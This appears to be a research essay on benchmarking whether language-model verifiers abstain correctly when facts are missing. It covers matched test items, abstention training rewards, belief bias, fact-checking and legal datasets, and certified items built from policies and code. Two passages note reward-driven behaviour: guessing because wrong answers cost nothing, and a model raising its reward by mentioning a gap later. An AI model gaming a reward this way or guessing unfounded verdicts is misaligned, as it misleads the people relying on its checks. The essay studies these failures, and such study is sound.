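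A direct test would keep the facts the same and vary only the question. A tester could show two groups of models the same 20 accounts out of 40, where all 20 use two-factor login. One group would be asked how many of the 40 accounts use it, and the other whether "all 40 accounts use it" is true, false or undetermined. If the first group gave more unfounded answers, the wording would be the cause.

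Proof length explains part of the over-abstention on logic items. Many missing-premise tests use school mathematics problems that current models solve easily when complete, so the models have little reason to abstain wrongly. Revealing that error requires hard items whose answers are settled by the facts shown. Length isn't the only factor. Canoğlu and Qara also used PrOntoQA, whose items all have five-step proofs and are either true or false, and the models abstained only once in 1,000 answers. PrOntoQA's rules are simpler than ProofWriter's, and a model that expects every item to be settled has less reason to abstain.

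Long proofs can also have the opposite effect. In the 2023 BoardgameQA results, an older model gave far more unfounded verdicts when the proofs were longer.

Reasoning training may also make models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared pairs of models from six families. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did worse.

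The usual reward for reasoning training would explain this. A model earns a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so it never loses by guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of the Tülu models released after each stage of training and found that abstention fell at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Yet the models in Canoğlu and Qara's study also use reasoning, and they over-abstained. The two findings are compatible if longer reasoning makes a definite answer more likely. The extra steps may complete the proof when an item is settled, but they give the model more chances to invent missing facts when it is undetermined.

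Some of the evidence fits this idea. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the model s1.1 reason longer, its accuracy on answerable mathematics rose, while its recall on unanswerable problems stayed level in one dataset and fell in another. In the ProofWriter results, the two models that abstained most ran at low or default reasoning effort, and the other three ran at high effort or with extended thinking. But these are different models, so effort may not be the cause. GPT-5 Nano ran at high effort and still got only 57.6% of ProverQA right. Running one model on matched pairs at several reasoning limits would test the idea properly.

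### Training models to abstain

Training can greatly increase abstention, though models usually then do somewhat worse on answerable questions. Gu and colleagues tried two methods. In the simpler one, a model earned 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, lost 1 point for abstaining on a complete problem, and got 0 for any wrong answer. In the other, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first had to write whether the question was answerable, and to stop and abstain if it decided it wasn't. Extra rewards encouraged the model to act on its judgement and to stop early when a fact was missing.

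| | Abstains when a fact is missing | Correct when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | | |
| before training | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| simple reward | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking** | | |
| before training | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| simple reward | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they noticed a gap, up from about 40%. Their remaining failures on incomplete questions came mostly from not noticing the gap, particularly for Qwen3, which still missed it in 27% of those questions. Neither model abstained on complete questions before training, but afterwards the DeepSeek model did so on 7.6% of them and Qwen3 on 5.3%.

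Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how often facts are missing. The DeepSeek model gained about 70 percentage points on incomplete questions and lost 5 on complete ones. If only 1 question in 100 were incomplete, the training would replace about 0.7 unfounded answers with abstentions and lose about 5 correct answers per 100 questions. It would then be worthwhile only if an unfounded answer did at least seven times as much harm as a lost correct one.

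Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a model for stopping once it has noticed that something is missing. If its reasoning has n sentences and first mentions the gap in sentence k, the wasted share is (n − k)/n. The reward is 0.5, plus 0.5 for a correct response, minus half the wasted share. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then correctly abstains has wasted three quarters of its reasoning, so it receives a reward of 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 12, the reward would have been about 0.92.

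A model could also raise this reward by mentioning the gap later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained models mainly shortened their reasoning. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, recall on unanswerable questions rose by 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the results section (the abstract gives the gain as 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Penalising length directly shortened the reasoning even more but lowered accuracy by 0.09. Rewarding only correct responses lowered accuracy by 0.02, so the benefit of the more elaborate reward is mostly efficiency.

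Mohamadi and colleagues used their penalty scheme as a training reward. On difficult problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH, they trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Correct among the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

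A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by about 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers further, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and gave about a quarter fewer correct answers. A penalty of 20 made another model abstain on every puzzle about liars and truth-tellers.

Such training could reduce guessing on hard verification items, but because all of those problems have solutions, it wouldn't teach a model to distinguish a missing fact from a proof it failed to find. It might also make the model abstain more on long proofs, which is already the main error on ProverQA.

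Matched pairs could train a model to avoid both errors if it earned the reward only when it got both items right. The settled items should include long proofs, because a model trained only on short ones could still take a long search as a sign that nothing follows.

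## What is lost in realism, and attempts to recover it

Even a model that got every matched pair right would have shown its skill only on short, tidy texts. Certified items can have exact labels because they use a fixed vocabulary, a single page of evidence, a precisely worded property, and undisputed facts. Verifiers rarely work under these conditions in practice.

### What the items leave out

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 101 different words in ProofWriter and 4,351 in FOLIO. ProofWriter's makers chose its attributes and sentence patterns in advance, so a verifier never has to work out that two terms mean the same thing. A company's records can require this, since one page may call two-factor login "MFA" and another "2-step verification".

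The evidence is also short. According to Canoğlu and Qara, the average item has 5.3 premises in FOLIO and 15.3 in ProofWriter. By contrast, in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave language models complete US Supreme Court opinions with a median length of 17,607 words. A working verifier often also has to choose which files to open and decide when it has looked far enough. Suppose an agent can read 20 of 40 accounts and stops after 10. It will still be right to answer "undetermined" about all 40, but it might have missed an account that breaks the rule.

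A solver needs an exact property. "Every administrator account uses two-factor login" is nearly exact, but many real requirements use words such as "adequate" or "timely". The author of a test item can define "timely" as "within 24 hours", but that definition settles a question a human auditor would have to argue about.

### Proof and likelihood

The facts in a certified item are stipulated to be true, whereas real evidence consists of reports that may be false. If a log lists account 7 as having two-factor login, we can be certain only that the log contains that entry. Even a log that lists two-factor login for all 40 accounts doesn't entail that all 40 have it. By this standard nearly every practical check is undetermined, and a verifier that always reported this would be useless.

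Most item makers avoid the problem by treating every report as accurate. A tester should state that assumption among the shown facts, since a careful verifier might otherwise withhold a verdict because the log could be wrong.

Another option is to ask about a probability. Suppose all 40 accounts have an entry recording two-factor login, and each entry is right with probability 99.9%. The shown facts don't state whether errors in different entries are related. Three properties then have three different verdicts:

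| The probability that all 40 accounts comply is ... | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| at least 95% | true | The chance of any error is at most 40 × 0.1% = 4%. |
| at least 99% | undetermined | It is 99.9% if the errors always occur together, but about 96.1% if they are independent. |
| at least 99.95% | false | It can't exceed the 99.9% for a single account. |

The two cases in the middle row form a witness pair, but each is a probability distribution instead of a world. Items like these would test whether a verifier can tell "very likely" from "as likely as the requirement demands". None of the datasets discussed so far includes such items.

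### Everyday knowledge

Suppose an item states that Tom is a bachelor and asks whether Tom is unmarried. Any reader will answer "true". But if no formula links "bachelor" to "married", the certified verdict will be "undetermined", as it was for Joey the Ocellated wild turkey.

The remedy is to add a rule that no bachelor is married, which philosophers call a meaning postulate. It is hard to know when enough of these rules have been added. ProofWriter's 101 words make 5,050 pairs, which a person could read through in a few days, but FOLIO's 4,351 words make about 9.5 million. A single item with 20 content words has only 190 pairs, so checking item by item is feasible, though it will miss connections among three or more words.

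Some of the missing knowledge is hard to notice because people take it for granted. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, use these premises:

- No artists are bakers.
- All bakers are chemists.

Psychologists count "some chemists are not artists" as the correct conclusion from "all bakers are chemists" and "no bakers are artists". That assumes there are some bakers. In standard first-order logic, both premises are true when no bakers exist, so a solver will find a world with no bakers in which every chemist is an artist. It will then certify the conclusion as undetermined, although psychologists count it as valid. Adding the premise "there is at least one baker" removes the disagreement.

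Telling the verifier to use only the shown facts doesn't fully solve the problem. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, include this item:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

The premises don't determine the conclusion, and the instruction is meant to stop a verifier from using outside knowledge about roses to answer "true". But the instruction can't require it to ignore the meaning of "bachelor". It is debatable whether "roses are flowers" is a fact about roses or part of the meaning of "rose", so a tester should avoid properties like this one or state that the category is open.

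### Belief bias and "nothing follows"

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and language models tend to judge believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid. On an undetermined item, this bias would lead a verifier to pass or fail the property according to whether it sounds right, although the facts shown support neither verdict.

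Most studies of belief bias offer only the answers "valid" and "invalid", so they can't show when a model wrongly treats an unbelievable conclusion as false. In another of Poddar and colleagues' items, the premises are that all insects need oxygen and that mice need oxygen, and the conclusion is that mice are insects. A model that ignores the premises and relies on what it knows about mice will answer "invalid" and be marked correct. With three answers available, it would probably choose "false" and be wrong, because the premises don't rule out that mice are insects.

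Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was below 2 points for the four most accurate models and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures probably overstate the effect of belief. Half of the 160 items use invented words, and Poddar and colleagues group conclusions containing them with the unbelievable ones. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of 52 points between the two groups. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid conclusions. After allowing for how readily each model accepts any conclusion, the average gap attributable to belief falls to roughly 4 points. *Exploring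 Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024) avoids this problem by putting abstract items in their own category.

Syllogisms also provide an early test of whether models answer "nothing follows" when that is correct. Eisape and colleagues used all 64 ways of combining two premises with "all", "some", "none" and "some are not". In 37 of them, no conclusion of these kinds follows. For example, "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists" don't establish any such relation between artists and chemists. The models chose among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". Google's PaLM 2 models scored close to 0% on the 37 combinations. The 139 people in an earlier experiment were also reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but much less so.

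Those models were trained only to predict text, and Eisape and colleagues found that the reluctance was especially severe with their step-by-step prompt. The reluctance is therefore weak evidence about current systems. Canoğlu and Qara tested five recent models, which recognised about 95% of undetermined items, though they chose among three answers instead of nine.

The 37 combinations readily supply certified items. The negation of each possible conclusion is another of the eight. For example, "all artists are chemists" is false exactly when "some artists are not chemists" is true. If none of the eight follows, neither does the negation of any of them, so all eight are undetermined. That makes 296 items, or 222 if we count equivalent wordings such as "no artists are chemists" and "no chemists are artists" once. Each item should state that artists, bakers and chemists exist.

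### What invented words fix and cost

Test items can exclude everyday knowledge by using words that have no meaning. Poddar and colleagues turn "all calculators are machines" into "all blargs are zimons", and the PrOntoQA dataset has sentences such as "every lempus is a lorpus". Readers have no knowledge of blargs to add to the stated facts, so the label holds for the English as well as the formulas.

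Strong models usually give the same answer to the ordinary and invented versions of a syllogism. In Poddar and colleagues' study, the six most accurate models did so at least 92% of the time.

Invented words may also remove the temptation that a test is supposed to measure. An agent that sees only 20 of 40 accounts, all with two-factor login, may assume that the other 20 have it too, because one administrator often configures all the accounts the same way. If it sees only 20 of 40 blargs, all of them zimons, it has less reason to expect anything of the rest. An agent could therefore give few unfounded passes on blargs but more on accounts. Running both versions of every item would show how much the expectation contributes to unfounded passes.

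*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared task with 960 syllogisms written in ordinary words and balanced for validity and believability. The score divides accuracy by a number that grows with the influence of believability, so a system can't do well by guessing from content. One entrant, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), greatly reduced that influence by converting each argument to an abstract structure before judging it. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) had found a similar benefit when models wrote the premises as formulas instead of reasoning in English. Verifiers could use the same technique on realistic text, at the risk of translation errors.

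Chen and colleagues built JustLogic from real sentences, but combined them so that the verdicts don't depend on real-world facts. Their program generates an argument's structure, then fills it with sentences drawn at random from a collection of more than a million, such as "fertilizers contain phosphorus". The dataset has a vocabulary of 10,557 words. To check that prior knowledge doesn't help, they hid the premises and asked GPT-4 to guess each verdict. It was right on 33.7% of JustLogic's items, where chance is 33.3%. It was right on 40.0% of FOLIO's, partly because some conclusions there, such as which country won the most Olympic medals, are general knowledge.

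JustLogic's labels are reliable too. Chen and colleagues had a program check every combination of truth values for all 7,000 items, and its results matched 6,972 of the labels. But the undetermined items are easy to spot. A true or false statement appears in the premises, whereas an undetermined one comes from outside the argument. Chen and colleagues report that a rule using this and one other cue, without any reasoning, scores 79.6%. The 18 people they tested averaged 73.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%.

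Everyday knowledge can still cause errors, because the program treats two sentences as different unless their text matches. If the premises establish that "dogs are capable of barking", the program could present "dogs can bark" as undetermined.

### When people judge that evidence is missing

Fact-checking datasets use real claims, but their labels are less certain. In FEVER, released in 2018, annotators checked about 185,000 claims against Wikipedia and marked those they could neither support nor refute as "not enough info". SciFact does something similar with scientific claims and research abstracts. Unlike template items, both datasets include paraphrase, background knowledge and evidence that only partly bears on a claim.

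Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a system on SciFact that works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions and marks the critical ones.
2. A smaller model compares each condition with the evidence, sentence by sentence.
3. The system answers "refuted" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "supported" if it supports all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise.

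Every SciFact claim that Abdaljalil and colleagues tested must have had the label "not enough information". In their control experiments, accuracy rose to 100% when they switched off the comparison with the evidence, so that the system defaulted to that label, and fell to 0% when they forced a definite answer. With the comparison on, accuracy was between 39.5% and 40.5% for all six language models they tried in the first step, so the system gave an apparently unfounded verdict on about 60% of the claims. They present the roughly 40% figure as ordinary accuracy.

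Other researchers create insufficiency by removing part of an existing test item. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose that option between 15.6% and 38.2% of the time. GPT-5 chose it 19.2% of the time, although it had answered about 83% of the original questions correctly.

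The label is doubtful, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option but none of the evidence. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the options are vitamins A, D and K and "insufficient information". The question still has an answer, vitamin C, so the three listed vitamins are false rather than undetermined, and the right response is "none of these". The low scores show that models will pick a wrong option when the right one is absent, but a model that rejects "insufficient information" because the question gives enough information to answer it may be reasoning well. To make an item undetermined, the tester would have to delete the symptom or test result that distinguishes the right option from another.

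The legal study has the most realistic evidence and unusually firm labels. Zhang and colleagues used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. They supplied the later opinion and asked whether it overruled the earlier case. The permitted answers were "true", "false" and "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".

| | True | False | Unknown |
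|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |

Gemini over-abstained on more than half of the items, and GPT-5 gave the opposite verdict on almost a quarter. Length and old-fashioned language don't fully explain Gemini's result. When Zhang and colleagues asked it the open question of which case the opinion had overruled, it named the right case or cases 173 times. So it could often find the answer but answered "unknown" when that option was available.

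This study contains no undetermined items, so it can't show whether Gemini's caution would be useful elsewhere. A tester could make some by cutting the passages in which the Court overrules the earlier case, though a lawyer would have to confirm that the rest of the opinion doesn't imply the overruling. An opinion about an unrelated case would not work, because a complete opinion is a real example of a closed world. A court overrules a decision through its opinion, so if the complete text contains no overruling, the correct verdict is "false".

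The table compares these sources of labels. The figure for FOLIO is its 980 hours of work divided by its 1,430 conclusions.

| | Basis of the label | Main weakness | Material | Cost of another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template items checked by a solver | proof or witness pair | everyday meanings missing from the formulas | short lists of simple sentences | almost nothing |
| FOLIO | writers' judgement and an inference engine | formulas that don't match the English | short stories | about 41 minutes of work |
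| FEVER and SciFact | annotators' reading | overlooked evidence | claims with encyclopedia or research text | a person's reading time |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | removal of the right option | the question may still have an answer | medical exam questions | almost nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | the Court's explicit statement | no undetermined items | complete legal opinions | legal review |

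### Do results on clean items carry over?

A limited search found no study that tests the same models on certified undetermined items and on realistic verification, then measures how well one result predicts the other. The closest evidence is from Poddar and colleagues, who found that models' accuracy on syllogisms correlates strongly with their place in a public ranking of chatbots by user preference (0.83, where 1 means the order is identical). The comparison covers 12 models, and the correlation may only reflect that better models do better at most tasks. The public ranking also doesn't measure whether a chatbot gives unfounded verdicts.

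An abstention rate measured on ProofWriter is unlikely to apply to an audit without adjustment, because abstention varies so much among realistic tasks. Abstention rates in AbstentionBench varied widely across datasets, and Gemini's two results on the same legal opinions differ greatly because of the form of the question.

The main argument for certified items is that a model's failure on one can't be blamed on a doubtful label. This argument doesn't depend on transfer. By contrast, Abdaljalil and colleagues' 60% error rate mixes the system's mistakes with those of SciFact's annotators in unknown proportions. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that researchers need to diagnose deductive ability separately from knowledge.

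The argument holds only if the certified verdict is also right for the English, and the examples of the bachelor and the missing bakers show how the verdict can be wrong. Even when the label is sound, a model may have failed for several reasons, such as misreading the instructions or odd content disrupting its reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of odd content by comparing five models' results on conclusions that are true in reality with their results on false ones. They found no consistent difference, which makes odd content an unlikely explanation for failures on JustLogic.

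A verifier that fails a clean item may still pass a realistic one. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* includes the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. People and models both did better when the rule resembled one from ordinary life. A verifier might mishandle an item about made-up "blargs" and still cope with one about administrator accounts. Success on clean items doesn't reliably carry over either. For example, JustLogic's 79.6% rule would be useless on a real log.

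Testing whether results on template items carry over to realistic ones would take fairly little work. A tester could write one certified pair about accounts as template sentences, as an administrator's report and as a folder of log files, and have a person check that each version contains the same facts. If the models that give the most unfounded verdicts on the templates also do so on the folders, template results would be a useful guide to results on the folders, which take more work to make.

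### Material that is already formal

Some real documents, such as access policies and programs, already have an exact meaning because computers execute them as written. A tester can therefore withhold part of one and certify the verdict without translating English into a formal language. None of the studies described in this section does this to test language models. The three-verdict monitors for event logs do certify "inconclusive" on real systems, but they are themselves verifiers rather than tests of verifiers.

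Amazon's Zelkova tool already translates cloud access policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Many such systems refuse any request that no policy allows, and an explicit refusal overrides any permission. Suppose the property is "Ann can read the payroll file", and the verifier sees all the policies except one.

| Visible policies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| one explicitly refuses Ann | false |
| one allows Ann and none refuses her | undetermined, because the hidden policy may refuse her |
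| none mentions Ann | undetermined, because the hidden policy may allow her |

No set of visible policies can establish "true", because a hidden refusal would override them all. The solver has to consider every policy that could be the hidden one. The tester can't just delete the hidden policy and run the system's own evaluator, because the evaluator would treat the policy as nonexistent and return a definite answer in every row.

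In a network configuration, the property to check might be that nobody on the internet can reach a database. If traffic has to pass through two firewalls, the tester can show only one. When that firewall blocks the traffic, the property is true regardless of the other. When it lets the traffic through, the property is undetermined. The witness pair is two complete configurations, one that blocks the traffic and one that doesn't. A network engineer could load both into a simulator and confirm the difference without reading any logic.

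In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program. One of the Act's rules makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. Suppose a test item states that Ann was born in the UK and that her mother is neither a citizen nor settled, but withholds her father's status. "Ann is a citizen" is then undetermined. Adding that her father doesn't qualify either won't make the claim false, because the Act contains other routes to citizenship. The item would have to include them all and state that there are no more. Even then, a proof that an item is undetermined covers only the encoded rules, because a court can be needed to decide whether a term such as "settled" applies to a particular family.

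**Code with withheld modules.** Suppose a payment program subtracts an amount from a balance whenever the function `approve` returns "yes", and the property to check is that the balance never becomes negative. The tester withholds the code of `approve`. One possible version approves only amounts that the balance can cover, and another approves everything. The property holds with the first version and fails with the second, so the visible code does not determine whether it holds. A single test run can show the failure. Showing that the property holds requires a proof covering every possible balance and amount, but the tester can make the proof easy by choosing a simple version of `approve`. To create a matching item with a determined answer, the tester can add a line to the visible code that rejects any amount above the balance, which makes the property true whatever `approve` does.

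A function's name can bring everyday knowledge back into the item. If the withheld function were called `has_sufficient_funds`, a reviewer would reasonably assume that it checks the balance, and many would pass the program. Both hidden versions would still be possible, so the certified verdict would remain "undetermined". A tester who wants to measure how far verifiers trust names can try both this name and a neutral one and compare the answers. Otherwise, it is safer to use a neutral name and state that the function may contain any code that returns "yes" or "no".
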